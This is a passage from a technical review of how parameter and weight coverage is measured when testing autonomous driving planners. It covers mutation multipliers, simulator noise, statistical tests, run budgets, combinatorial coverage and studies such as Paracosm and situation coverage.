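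The six-out-of-six result depends heavily on the extreme multipliers. With only 0.9 and 1.1, two weights would have counted as covered under the path comparison. Adding 0.5, 1.5 and 2 would have raised this to four. The speeding penalty was covered only with the multiplier 0, and the curvature penalty only with 10. A coverage figure therefore means little unless the tester reports the multipliers tried.

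The number of scenarios that cover a weight also does not reliably show how sensitive the planner is to it. Seven scenarios covered the lateral acceleration factor, but only when it changed by at least 50%. Six covered the deceleration penalty, and a 10% increase in that penalty was enough to change a drive.

Laurent and colleagues' explanation of the curvature penalty does not match their data. They write that relaxing the penalty lets the car turn more suddenly and take a safer path between the slowing vehicle ahead and the fast one behind. But according to their table, removing or halving the penalty changed nothing, and only making it ten times larger changed the path. Increasing a fixed penalty can only turn the planner away from paths that incur it. If the table is right, the original car must have exceeded the curvature limit at some point, and the heavier penalty stopped it from doing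 so. The table may also be wrong and the explanation right.

The claim that the new path is safer has little support in either case. The car's closest approach did not change in the distance comparison, even with a threshold of zero. When Laurent and colleagues removed the speeding penalty, the car got clear of the two crossing objects sooner, which may well be safer, but it still came just as close to them.

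Three of the ten scenarios are enough for full coverage by path: the two crossing objects, the slowing vehicle with a fast one behind, and the approach to a slowing vehicle. None of these contains a parked car or a junction, so a tester who kept only these three would have full weight coverage but no evidence about how the car turns right or overtakes a parked vehicle.

A scenario that covers no weight even by path, such as the straight drive, can still expose faults. A faulty planner might brake or swerve whenever a vehicle passes in the opposite lane, and the straight drive would reveal this immediately. The scenario scored zero because the original planner didn't react to the passing vehicle, which is the correct behaviour. Laurent and colleagues therefore go too far when they recommend removing such scenarios for not challenging the planner.

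### From weights to thresholds

In 2021, Laurent and Arcaini extended the idea from the weights of one planner to the parameters of decision systems in general. The 2023 criterion from Laurent and colleagues applies to thresholds as well as cost weights. Because simulators are often slightly random, it also needs statistics to distinguish real differences from noise.

The seven multipliers work less well for thresholds. An example from *ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024), which presents a method for tracing the causes of driving accidents, shows why. LAV, an open-source driving system, uses a neural network to estimate from camera images the probability that it should brake, and it brakes if the estimate exceeds 0.1. In a simulation, a red truck looked enough like a red traffic light to raise the estimate to about 0.2, and the car stopped in the middle of a roundabout. Raising the threshold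 to 0.5 prevented the stop.

The roundabout clearly covers this threshold. But if a tester multiplied the threshold by 0, the car would brake whenever the estimate was above zero. Feng and colleagues report that the estimate is normally close to zero. If it is usually slightly above zero, the car might hardly move in any scenario, and almost any test would then cover the threshold. Multiplying a cost weight by 0 removes a consideration from the decision, whereas multiplying this threshold by 0 makes the car brake more readily. Multiplying by 10 would raise the threshold to 1, so the car would never brake because of the estimate.

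The multipliers can also miss threshold values that change the planner's choice. Suppose a planner adds a penalty of 5 to any path faster than 40 km/h. Before the penalty, a path at 48 km/h costs 3 and a path at 56 km/h costs 2. Both exceed the limit, so their costs rise to 8 and 7, and the planner chooses the faster path. If the limit were 50, only the faster path would incur the penalty, and the planner would choose the slower one. The seven multipliers give limits of 0, 20, 36, 44, 60, 80 and 400. Both paths incur the penalty at the first four limits and neither does at the last three, so the planner chooses the faster path every time. Costs do not change linearly with a threshold, so testing the extremes cannot establish what happens at the values in between.

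Covering every parameter also takes many runs in a full driving system. Feng and colleagues count more than 1,100 configurable parameters in Apollo, Baidu's driving system. Applying seven multipliers to each would produce more than 7,700 altered copies, and a tester would have to run all of them in every scenario.

### Weights that no scenario can cover

Some weights may be unable to affect any decision. Laurent and colleagues call the requirement to cover such a weight infeasible and suggest reporting it as a possible problem in the planner. No algorithm can always distinguish these weights from ones that a broader set of tests would cover.

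A tester can sometimes tell from the design that a weight has no effect. Suppose the planner penalizes paths that curve more sharply than a set limit, but the code that lists candidate paths already excludes them. No path ever incurs the penalty, so changing its weight makes no difference. The tester can leave the weight out of the coverage total without running a simulation. It may still be worth telling the designers, who may have wanted a backup check or may wrongly believe that the penalty is what keeps the car from turning sharply.

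When the design gives no answer, a tester can search for a scenario that covers the weight, as in *Achieving Weight Coverage for an Autonomous Driving System with Search-based Test Generation* (2020). Finding such a scenario shows that the requirement is feasible, but failing to find one doesn't show that it is infeasible. In *Generating Intended Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Arcaini, Castellano and colleagues (2021) describe the related aim of generating scenarios that cover different types of decision, such as avoiding too much curvature, and different types of manoeuvre, such as turning while accelerating.

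As a shortcut, Shin suggests treating a mutated message as equivalent if it doesn't change the car's steering or throttle in any scenario in the test set. For weights, this would reward bad testing. If the test set contained only the straight drive, all 42 mutants would count as equivalent, leaving nothing to cover. A tester needs a reason to declare a weight infeasible other than that the existing tests don't cover it.

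### Controller gains

A threshold of zero worked for the path comparison because the planner chooses from a fixed list of paths. A small change to a weight usually does not change which path ranks first, so the drive is exactly the same. Half of the 42 mutants produced no difference in any scenario.

A controller gain is a number that sets how strongly a controller reacts to an error, such as the car's distance from the centre of its lane. Unlike a weighted decision rule, the controller doesn't choose from a list of options, so any change to the gain changes the steering a little.

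Suppose a car starts 0.4 metres from the centre of its lane, and at each step its controller removes a fraction of the remaining error equal to the gain. With a gain of 0.5, the error falls from 0.4 to 0.2, then 0.1, then 0.05. With a gain of 0.55, it falls to 0.18, then 0.081, then about 0.036. The two paths are never more than 2 centimetres apart, but with a threshold of zero, the scenario covers the gain. Every scenario in which the car is ever off centre also covers it, so the result is useless for comparing tests.

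Raising the threshold is not enough on its own to fix the problem. The table gives the largest gap between the original path and the altered one.

| Multiplier | Gain | Largest gap in metres |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | approaches 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.021 |
| 1.1 | 0.55 | 0.020 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.200 |
| 10 | 5 | grows without limit |

A threshold of 0.15 metres rules out the small differences, but the multipliers 0, 2 and 10 still produce larger ones. With a gain of 5, the car overcorrects to 1.6 metres off centre on the other side after one step and is 6.4 metres off after two. Almost any scenario would detect that, even if the gain mattered little to the original drive.

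The tester therefore also has to limit the range of values. The car settles in its lane for any gain between 0 and 2, but a sensible range would be narrower. With gains from 0.25 to 0.75 and a threshold of 0.15 metres, this gentle correction no longer covers the gain. A scenario that starts with the car a metre off centre does cover it, because all the gaps are two and a half times as large. The criterion can then separate demanding scenarios from easy ones, but the result depends on the range and threshold that the tester chose.

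It is also doubtful that a gain corresponds to a type of decision. The argument for covering cost weights was that they determine which consideration takes priority, but a gain determines how closely the car follows a path the planner has already chosen. A test that exercises a gain may be useful, but for a different reason.

### Weighted rewards in an MDP

Laurent and colleagues define coverage for planners that use their weights every time they choose a path. In an MDP, designers often use weights earlier, in a reward or cost function that determines which policy is best. The finished policy may be just a table of actions, in which case changing a weight afterwards has no effect. The definition therefore needs an extension, which is not part of the published work. Under this extension, a scenario covers a weight if changing the weight to some other value leads to a new best policy that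 behaves differently in that scenario.

On a floor where the warehouse robot slips with probability 0.10, crossing takes 1 minute and breaks the robot with probability 0.10. Each attempt at the detour takes 3 minutes, and the way is blocked a fifth of the time, so the robot needs 1.25 attempts on average, or 3.75 minutes. Taking the detour breaks the robot with probability 0.05. The designers give a broken robot a weight of 100 and each minute a weight of 1.

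| Policy | Expected cost | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Cross | 0.10 × 100 + 1 × 1 | 11 |
| Detour | 0.05 × 100 + 3.75 × 1 | 8.75 |

Taking the detour is the best policy until the charge for breakage falls below 55 or the charge per minute rises above about 1.82. Multiplying the breakage charge by 0 or 0.5 therefore changes the best policy, as does multiplying the per-minute charge by 2 or 10, which shows that both weights matter. On the original floor, where the slip probability is 0.02, crossing is both faster and safer than the detour. No positive charges would make the detour better, so a test on that floor covers neither weight.

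The tester has to recompute the best policy for every altered weight. This is easy with three states but can take a long time for a large model. If a neural network learned the policy, the tester has to retrain the network each time.

In larger models, the new policy may differ from the old one only in states that the scenario never reaches, so the tester has to compare the robot's actions in the scenario and not just the two tables. Larger models may also have several equally good policies, and the program may return a different one for reasons unrelated to the weight, so the tester should make the program break ties the same way every time.

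### Whether the weight has the right value

Coverage shows that a weight matters in a scenario, but not that its value is right. In the example of the car near the cyclist, suppose an engineer mistypes the risk weight as 7 instead of 10. Keeping the lane now has a cost of 4.2 and swerving has a cost of 4.7, so the car stays in its lane and passes close to the cyclist. The scenario still covers all three weights when tested with the seven multipliers, so coverage is 100% with either the intended or the mistyped weight.

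A weight can be harmful even when it serves a sensible purpose. *NII's Where is The Hazard* (2021), a poster from Japan's National Institute of Informatics, describes an industrial planner that crashes in some configurations and not in others. In its example, the weight on keeping a safe distance is too large, so the car stays away from other vehicles and cannot make the aggressive manoeuvre that would have prevented the crash. This scenario would cover the safe-distance weight because a different value changes the drive, but the tester has to look at the crash to learn that the original value was bad.

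Calò, Arcaini and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Avoidable Collision Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, turn this into a test. They call a collision avoidable if the same planner, with a different configuration, would not have crashed. They compared two search methods. One finds a collision and then looks for a configuration that avoids it, while the other looks for both together. The combined search found more avoidable collisions, because the two-step search often found crashes so severe that no configuration could prevent them.

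This test is stricter than coverage, because the altered drive has to be better than the original, not just different. Even a better drive does not prove that the original weights were wrong. Calò, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Search-Based Testing and Automatic Reconfiguration of a Path Planner*, warn that weights chosen to prevent one collision may fail to prevent others. They therefore also searched for weights that would prevent several collisions at once, while keeping the changes to the original weights small.

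They concluded that no single configuration of the planner is best, and rebuilt it to change its own weights as conditions change. The definition of coverage needs another adjustment for such a planner, because each weight no longer has one original value to compare with. A tester could alter the rule that sets the weights, or freeze a weight at the value it had in a particular scenario, and the two approaches could give different answers.

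## Measuring parameter coverage when runs are random

If a tester halves a weight and the car takes a different path, the new path can be attributed to the weight only if the car would otherwise have repeated its original path. In the 2019 experiment by Laurent and colleagues, the car evidently would have done so, because half of their mutants drove exactly like the original and survived even a threshold of zero. That could hardly have happened if the simulator had added even a little random noise, since a threshold of zero would then have killed every mutant, including an exact copy of the original planner.

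### Noise in driving simulators

A simulator can in principle repeat a run exactly if it fixes its random numbers in advance and computes the physics the same way each time. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists mutation testing among the methods that rely on this repeatability. It also names several things that can prevent exact repetition, including the physics computation, image rendering and programs running at the same time.

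Runs of the Autonomoose driving system vary in timing because its processes exchange messages through the Robot Operating System without waiting for one another. Klikovits and Arcaini (2021), in *Handling Noise in Search-Based Scenario Generation for Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured the effect of this noise in a scenario where another car ignores a stop sign as the car under test tries to cross. They ran the scenario 30 times for each of a range of starting positions of the other car. The smallest distance between the cars could vary by several metres across runs from the same position, and no starting position produced a collision every time.

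Other simulators have similar problems. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) found significant variation in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, when tests repeated the same initial conditions and events. According to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), Osikowicz and colleagues found that a third of the driving scenarios they ran in CARLA were potentially flaky, meaning the same test might pass once and fail the next time. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports a much lower rate, 1% to 5%, depending on what counts as a failure.

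Noise can be a bigger problem for parameter coverage than these figures suggest. A car that overtakes a cyclist with a gap of 1.0 metre in one run and 1.8 metres in the next may pass a safety test both times. Parameter coverage compares the drives themselves, so it also picks up variation that doesn't affect the test result.

*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) suggests prioritizing results on which two simulators agree. That helps when one simulator has a fault that the other lacks, but the tester still has to decide whether a difference within either simulator is real.

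### From two runs to two distributions

In their 2023 study, Laurent and colleagues run each version of the system several times and use statistical methods to decide whether the results differ. A scenario then covers a parameter if some other value changes how likely the different outcomes are. If D(w, s) is the distribution of the chosen metric over repeated runs of scenario s with parameters w, the condition becomes:

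> D(w′, s) ≠ D(w, s) for some w′ that differs from w only in the i-th parameter.

When every run gives the same result, this reduces to the 2019 definition. Otherwise, the tester sees only a limited number of runs from each distribution and has to infer whether the distributions differ.

Laurent and colleagues tried the criterion on Autonomoose. They report that it distinguishes between scenarios and that suitable heuristics can keep the effort manageable. They don't name the statistical test or the heuristics in the abstract, but a standard test can illustrate the comparison.

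Suppose a tester runs the cyclist scenario five times with the original risk weight and five times with double that weight. The table gives the car's closest approach to the cyclist in each run, sorted from smallest to largest.

| Risk weight | Closest approach in metres |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.2, 1.5, 1.7, 2.0, 2.4 |
| Doubled | 1.9, 2.2, 2.6, 2.8, 3.1 |

The Mann–Whitney U test compares every run in one group with every run in the other. Here the altered car stays further from the cyclist in 22 of the 25 pairs. If the weight made no difference, all ten distances would come from the same distribution, and any division of them into two groups of five would be equally likely. Of the 252 possible divisions, 14 are at least this lopsided in either direction, so a difference this large would arise by chance 5.6% of the time.

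Testers conventionally require a figure below 5%, so they would not yet count the weight as covered. With only three runs of each version, no result could meet that standard, because even if every altered run stayed further away than every original run, a split that extreme in either direction would arise by chance 10% of the time.

The statistical test also determines which differences a tester can detect. Suppose the original car always passes at about 2 metres, while the altered car passes at 1 metre in half its runs and 3 metres in the other half. Neither car tends to stay further away than the other, so the Mann–Whitney test will usually miss the change. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, would detect it with 30 runs of each version.

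A difference can also be real but too small to matter. If the closest approach varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, about 16 runs of each version give an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of 0.3 metres. Detecting a shift of 0.1 metres takes about 140 runs of each, and 0.01 metres takes about 14,000. Changing a controller gain causes a slight shift in almost any scenario, and a tester could detect it with enough runs, so the comparison still needs a threshold for how large a difference counts.

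### How many runs a comparison needs

A comparison of collision rates needs more runs because each one yields only a yes or a no. Suppose the original car collides in 10% of runs and the altered car in 20%. If the tester uses a 5% significance level and wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the usual approximation for the number of runs of each version is:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

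The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With p₁ = 0.10 and p₂ = 0.20, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 196, or about 200 runs of each version. With 30 runs of each, the tester would expect about three collisions from one version and six from the other, and would detect the difference only about one time in five.

The weight may still matter even if a test finds no significant difference, so the tester learns more by estimating how large its effect could be. If each version collides in 20 of 200 runs, the estimated difference is zero, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6 percentage points either way. Changing the weight therefore probably doesn't move the collision rate by more than about 6 points, though that bound may not be precise enough.

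### False coverage from testing many mutants

A tester who tries seven altered values of each weight has seven chances to mistake noise for an effect. Suppose a weight has no influence on the driving. At a 5% significance level, each comparison has a 95% chance of correctly finding no difference. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that at least one finds a false difference is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. Because one killed mutant is enough to cover a weight, the tester would wrongly call this weight covered about 30% of the time.

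Over ten scenarios, there are 70 comparisons for each weight, and the chance of at least one error rises to 1 − 0.95⁷⁰, or about 97%. If none of the planner's six weights had any effect, the test set would still appear to cover 5.8 of them on average. A straight drive that covers none of the weights would appear to cover 1.8 of them on average, so it would look more like a demanding drive.

The comparisons are not independent, because the tester normally compares all seven mutants with the same runs of the original planner. If the original car passes unusually close to the cyclist in those runs, all seven mutants will seem to stay further away. False results therefore tend to occur together, which makes a scenario less likely to produce any. With equal numbers of runs and averages that roughly follow a normal distribution, the chance of wrongly counting the weight as covered falls from 30%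 to about 23% in one scenario, and from 97% to about 93% over ten. But the tester also uses the same original runs to test the other weights, so one unlucky set can make several irrelevant weights look important at once.

Fresh baseline runs for every mutant would restore independence, but they would nearly double the number of runs and bring the error rate back up to 30%. A stricter significance level is better. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, which gives about 0.7% for one weight in one scenario and 0.07% for one weight over ten scenarios. It works whether or not the comparisons share a baseline, because the chance of at least one error can't exceed the sum of the chances of each error.

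A stricter significance level requires more runs. Distinguishing a 10% collision rate from a 20% rate takes about 310 runs of each version at the 0.7% level and about 450 at the 0.07% level. These corrections keep the error rate at 5% for each weight, but a tester who wants at most a 5% chance of any error across all six weights and ten scenarios has to divide the 5% by 420.

### What the repeats cost

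The 2019 design runs 43 versions of the planner (the original and 42 mutants) in each of ten scenarios, which makes 430 runs. Doing each run 30 times raises the total to 12,900. Klikovits and Arcaini say that a typical Autonomoose run takes one to two minutes on a machine with a graphics processor. The table shows how long various designs would take on one such machine if every run took that long.

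| Design | Runs | Time on one machine |
|---|---|---|
| One run of each version in each scenario | 430 | 7–14 hours |
| 30 runs of each | 12,900 | 9–18 days |
| 200 runs of each | 86,000 | 60–119 days |
| 30 runs of each, using only the multipliers 0 and 10 | 3,900 | 3–5 days |
| 5 runs of each, then 200 fresh runs of selected pairs | 4,550 | 3–6 days |

Running simulations in parallel shortens the wait but not the total machine time, and parallel runs on one machine may interfere with each other. Klikovits and Arcaini avoided interference by giving each simulation its own cloud machine, and their study used nearly 180 machine-days.

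Using only the extreme multipliers cuts the number of runs by more than two-thirds and leaves fewer comparisons to correct for. With a linear cost function and no noise, the other five multipliers add no coverage. With noise, that is only a rule of thumb, because an effect might be large enough to detect at one multiplier but not at another.

The last design in the table tests only one mutant for each weight, since a single killed mutant is enough. The tester runs everything five times and, for each weight, picks the scenario and multiplier with the largest apparent difference. The tester then runs the original and the chosen mutant 200 more times each in that scenario. The test must use only these new runs, because the first five helped determine which pair to test and are likely to exaggerate its effect. With one test for each weight, the ordinary 5% level applies. The main risk is missing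 a real effect in the first round.

Adding runs one at a time and stopping as soon as the difference becomes significant makes a false positive more likely, because every check is another chance for random variation to produce a significant result. A tester who wants to save time by stopping early needs a sequential test, which sets a stricter threshold for each check.

### Searching for a scenario that covers a weight

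If the existing scenarios don't cover a weight, repeating them may not help. A tester can instead search for new ones, as in *Achieving Weight Coverage for an Autonomous Driving System with Search-based Test Generation*. In this kind of search, an algorithm proposes a scenario, the simulator runs it and an objective function scores the result. The algorithm then changes the most promising scenarios and tries again. In a summary of the research, Arcaini and colleagues explain that the objective functions specify the behaviour to cover, but the summary doesn't include the formulas or the coverage achieved.

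A score that records only whether a scenario covers the weight would give the search little guidance, because most scenarios would score zero. In a simulator without noise, the gap between the original and altered drives would also give little guidance, because it is often exactly zero.

A tester with access to the planner's costs could use a more gradual score. To cover a speeding penalty of 5, for example, the search could take the cost of the best path that breaks the speed limit, excluding the penalty, and subtract the cost of the best legal path. In the following invented example, the search moves another vehicle closer behind the car, which makes speeding up more attractive.

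| Vehicle behind | Best legal path | Best speeding path, without penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Far away | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Close | 7 | 5 | −2 |

In the first two scenarios, the car would obey the limit even without the penalty, but the falling score shows that the search is getting closer to covering the weight. In the last scenario, the speeding path has a cost of 10 with the penalty and 5 without it, while the legal path has a cost of 7. Removing the penalty therefore changes the decision, so the scenario covers the weight.

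Random noise can mislead such a search. Suppose it scores 1,000 scenarios by the difference in closest approach between the original and altered drives. Even if the weight never matters, and these differences vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, there is about an even chance that the largest exceeds a metre. The search will keep that scenario as its best result. *KNN-Averaging for Noisy Multi-objective Optimisation* (2021) found that genetic algorithms, which combine and alter their best candidates over many generations, tend to report such outliers unless they take noise into account.

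Running every candidate several times would reduce the problem but would leave fewer runs for exploring new scenarios. *KNN-Averaging* proposes averaging each result with those of similar scenarios that the search has already run, which requires no extra simulations. For example, if the other car started at 20 metres and 50 km/h, the algorithm might average the score with those from runs at 19 metres and 51 km/h.

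Klikovits and Arcaini compared the two approaches on the stop-sign scenario. They searched for cases where the cars came close while the other car was moving slowly, since the car under test should be able to avoid more of those collisions. Each method could run up to 500 simulations, and they then reran the final scenarios 30 times to check how good they were. The search without protection against noise had the best results before the reruns, but in the reruns its scenarios were generally no better than those from the other methods.

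Averaging over groups of 50 runs found better scenarios than running each candidate five times. The five repeats gave estimates at least as accurate, but left the search with only 10 generations instead of 50. When Klikovits and Arcaini doubled the number of candidates in each generation and kept the same budget, averaging no longer found better scenarios. They suggest that averaging works less well early in a search, when the candidates are still far apart.

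Their objectives did not include weight coverage, which may be harder to average. Moving the other car by a metre usually changes its distance from the car under test only slightly, but it can also change which path the planner chooses. Averaging over positions on both sides of that change would mix scenarios that cover the weight with scenarios that don't. Whatever the search method, the tester should confirm the final scenario with fresh runs of both versions of the planner.

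### The probability that a test reaches part of a model

Randomness also makes it uncertain which parts of a system a test will reach. *Test Model Coverage Analysis under Uncertainty* (Prasetya and Klomp, 2019) uses an MDP model of the system to calculate the probability of reaching them. A test is a sequence of actions, such as pressing a button and then entering a code. The same actions may lead to different states, and the tester cannot see which one the system is in. The modeller has to estimate the probability of each possible outcome of an action.

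Suppose a tester sends a request to a web service, which passes it to the main server with probability 0.9 and to a backup server with probability 0.1. Each run then covers the backup server with probability 0.1, and 29 runs give a 95% chance of covering it at least once, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05.

Testers often want to cover a certain share of the states, no matter which ones. If a test sends two requests, and the service assigns each independently, the test reaches both servers with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. Prasetya and Klomp point out that the usual model-checking logics cannot express such coverage goals. Their method works backwards from the end of the test, labelling each point with the probability that the rest of the run will meet the goal. They extend it to goals that count states.

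The tester's observations can change the probabilities. If only the backup server accepts a "retry" command, and the service accepts one during the test, the test must have reached the backup. Prasetya and Klomp allow for this by removing branches that could not have produced the observed sequence and rescaling the remaining probabilities at each branching point.

This rule can give the wrong answer when several branches remain possible. Suppose the main server always sends a receipt and the backup does so half the time. If the tester sees a receipt, the probability that the request went to the backup is 0.05 / 0.95, or about 5%. The rule leaves it at 10%, because both servers can send receipts, so neither branch is ruled out at the first step. To get the correct figure, the tester has to calculate the probability of each complete path and rescale only at the end.

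A test can reach a state without covering the parameters that matter there. For example, it might reach the backup server on every run without covering any of that server's settings.

A parameter that matters only in one state is still harder to cover when runs rarely reach that state. Suppose setting the backup server's time limit to zero makes every request to that server fail, while requests otherwise always succeed. The service's overall failure rate then rises from 0 to only 10%, and a tester needs about 80 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% significance level. If the tester could send every request straight to the backup, four runs of each version would be enough.

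## Combinations of parameters and gaps in their ranges

The single-parameter definition of coverage can miss weights that change a decision only when they change together. Suppose a car is behind a slow truck. Following the truck has a penalty of 3, all from a weight on lost time. Overtaking has a total penalty of 8, with 4 for swerving and 4 for speeding.

| Change | Cost of following | Cost of overtaking | Choice |
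|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 8 | follow |
| Swerving penalty set to 0 | 3 | 4 | follow |
| Speeding penalty set to 0 | 3 | 4 | follow |
| Both penalties set to 0 | 3 | 0 | overtake |

Raising either penalty makes overtaking even less attractive, so changing just one of them to any positive value would not make the car overtake. The scenario therefore covers only the weight on lost time, even though the car stays behind the truck only because of the two penalties. An engineer who mistook the penalties for unused weights could delete one without any effect, but deleting both would make the car overtake.

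MC/DC has the same difficulty in the earlier braking example when the car faces both an obstacle and a red light. Testing other situations can help in both cases. If following the truck had a cost of 5, removing either penalty would give overtaking a lower cost than following, so that scenario would cover both penalties.

A tester can also change two weights at once, but this takes many more runs. Six weights form 15 pairs, and seven multipliers for each weight give 49 combinations per pair. That makes 735 altered planners, compared with 42 for single changes. In the truck example, only three of the 49 combinations for the two penalties change the decision. One sets both penalties to 0, and two set one penalty to 0 and halve the other.

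### Covering combinations of values

Environment parameters can interact in the same way. A car might handle fog or a wet road alone, but not both together. A set of tests achieves t-way coverage if, for every group of t parameters, each combination of their values appears in at least one test. The four tests below achieve two-way, or pairwise, coverage of three parameters.

| Test | Weather | Road | Light |
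|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | clear | dry | day |
| 2 | clear | wet | night |
| 3 | fog | dry | night |
| 4 | fog | wet | day |

Any two values of different parameters appear together somewhere in the table. But no test combines fog, a wet road and darkness, so a failure that needs all three would go unnoticed. Three-way coverage would require all eight combinations.

The saving is much larger with more parameters. Ten parameters with three values each have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 configurations but only 405 value pairs, because there are 45 pairs of parameters and each has nine combinations of values. Each test includes 45 value pairs, so full pairwise coverage takes at least nine tests. With randomly chosen values, 77 tests have at least a 95% chance of including all 405 pairs. Three-way coverage involves 3,240 combinations.

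Measuring coverage of each parameter separately doesn't show which combinations were tested. *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) divides each parameter's range into intervals, or bins, and reports that more than 1,000 simulated scenarios covered all seven bins for vehicle speed, all eight for approach angle and all nine for initial distance. Nine tests could cover all these bins, but there are 504 possible combinations of them. The scenarios may have included most of these combinations, but the reported coverage doesn't show whether they did.

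*WM-Cov* (2026), a method for judging sets of simulated driving tests, takes a weighted average of single-parameter and pairwise coverage. With equal weights, a set that covers every bin of each parameter but only 40% of the pairs scores 70%. A tester would learn more from seeing the two figures separately.

Full pairwise coverage guarantees that each pair of values appears in some test, but that test may not show the pair's effect. Suppose a tester applies it to the weights in the truck example, setting each to zero, its original value or double that value. Some test must set both penalties to zero, but the same test might also set the weight on lost time to zero. Following and overtaking would then score the same, and the result would depend on how the planner breaks ties. Three-way coverage would also include a test that sets both penalties to zero and leaves the weight on lost time unchanged.

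### Gaps between tests

Speeds and distances can take any value in a range, so a tester has to divide them into intervals before counting combinations. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a procedure that chooses combinations of intervals and then samples values inside them.

Dispersion measures the gaps between tests as the radius of the largest ball, centred in the parameter space, that contains no test. With two parameters, the ball is a circle. Before calculating dispersion, the tester rescales every parameter to run from 0 to 1, so that metres and metres per second are comparable.

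Suppose a tester divides each range into ten equal intervals and tests every combination of their midpoints. The table shows how the number of tests grows if the spacing stays at 0.1.

| Parameters | Tests | Dispersion | Time at one minute per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.05 | 10 minutes |
| 2 | 100 | 0.07 | 1.7 hours |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.09 | 17 hours |
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.11 | 69 days |
| 10 | 10 billion | 0.16 | 19,000 years |

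When each parameter takes ten values, every extra parameter multiplies the number of tests by ten. The gaps between tests still widen, because the distance from a test to the corner of its cell grows with the number of dimensions. Testing all combinations of ten values for two parameters takes 100 tests, while just two values for each of ten parameters takes 1,024.

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) notes that testing on a grid assumes that properties such as the car's path vary smoothly between grid points. A planner that chooses from a list of paths can violate this assumption, because moving a parked car by a few centimetres may make the planner stop instead of swerve.

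### Paracosm's driving tests

The *Paracosm* test generator is designed to achieve t-way coverage of discrete parameters, such as the number of lanes, and low dispersion of continuous ones. It measures dispersion as the volume of the largest empty box rather than the radius of a ball. The width of the gap that a given volume represents depends on the number of parameters. An empty box with a volume of 0.043 could span 21% of each range with two parameters, 35% with three and 73% with ten.

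The tool picks discrete values at random. For continuous ranges, it uses a Halton sequence, a fixed list of evenly spread points, because random sampling tends to leave clusters and gaps. One parameter takes the values 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8 and so on, while another takes 1/3, 2/3, 1/9, 4/9 and so on.

The developers tested neural networks in three case studies. In one, a pedestrian steps into the road in front of a car. They varied the pedestrian's speed from 2 to 10 metres per second and the car's distance at that moment from 30 to 60 metres. They ran 100 tests with each method.

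| Method | Largest empty box | Tests with a collision | Fastest collision (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.092 | 7 | 10.5 |
| Halton | 0.041 | 10 | 11.3 |
| Random, then search for fast collisions | 0.109 | 13 | 11.1 |
| Halton, then search for fast collisions | 0.043 | 20 | 11.9 |
| Random, then search near close calls | 0.126 | 13 | 10.5 |
| Halton, then search near close calls | 0.043 | 13 | 11.4 |

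The Halton sequence more than halved the largest gap, but the difference between 7 and 10 collisions could easily be due to chance. The searches used 85 tests to explore, then tried three variations of each of the five highest-scoring tests. When the aim was fast collisions, many of the extra failures were probably variations on collisions already found, so twenty collisions are not evidence of twice as many separate problems as ten.

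Another case study shows an interaction between two parameters. The developers trained a network to identify the road in images of a two-lane road with five other cars at noon. They then tested it on 100 images, varying the number of lanes, the number of cars and the lighting. The table gives the average percentage of non-road pixels that the network labelled as road when there were five other cars.

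| | Noon | Evening |
|---|---|---|
| Two lanes | 5.1 | 22.4 |
| Four lanes | 20.2 | 7.1 |

Changing either the lanes or the lighting alone makes this error about four times as common, but changing both returns it almost to its original rate. A tester who changed one parameter at a time would probably expect a four-lane road in the evening to be the worst case. The pattern is nearly the same with no other cars, although each figure comes from only 10 to 16 images. The network's ability to find the actual road shows no such reversal and was worse in the evening on both roads.

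In the third case study, a car follows another vehicle. The developers varied three continuous parameters (the starting gap, the leading car's top speed and the fog density) and two discrete ones (the number of lanes and the leading car's colour). Fog had the clearest effect. The car barely moved in 15 of the 49 tests with denser fog, compared with 1 of the 51 with thinner fog.

The reported dispersion for this study is 0.043, but *Paracosm*'s definition requires small gaps within each combination of discrete values. Two lane counts and four colours make eight combinations, so at least one of them had 12 or fewer of the 100 tests. Twelve tests split the range of any continuous parameter into at most 13 gaps, the widest of which must span at least 1/13 of it. That leaves an empty box with a volume of at least 0.077, so 0.043 can only be the dispersion of all 100 tests pooled.

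### Situation coverage and random generation

Alexander, Hawkins and Rae's *Situation coverage* (2015) proposed measuring how many kinds of external situation a robot's tests include. In their example, a simulator has 15 junction shapes and four types of road user. This gives 19 items to cover if shapes and types are counted separately, or 60 if every combination is counted. They warned that tests could cover all 60 combinations and still miss a fault that depends on timing or on the directions in which the vehicles turn. But they expected the method to be a cost-effective way to find faults. Researchers at the University of York have since compared it with random generation in three studies.

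*Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (Hawkins and Alexander, 2019) divided three distances, such as the distance from the car's start to its destination, into six levels each, giving 216 combinations. Its situation coverage generator made random maps and discarded any whose combination it had already tested. It covered about 80% of the combinations, compared with 36% for random generation given the same computing time. Both methods found all seven planted faults. The average map revealed 5.05 faults with situation coverage and 4.50 with random generation.

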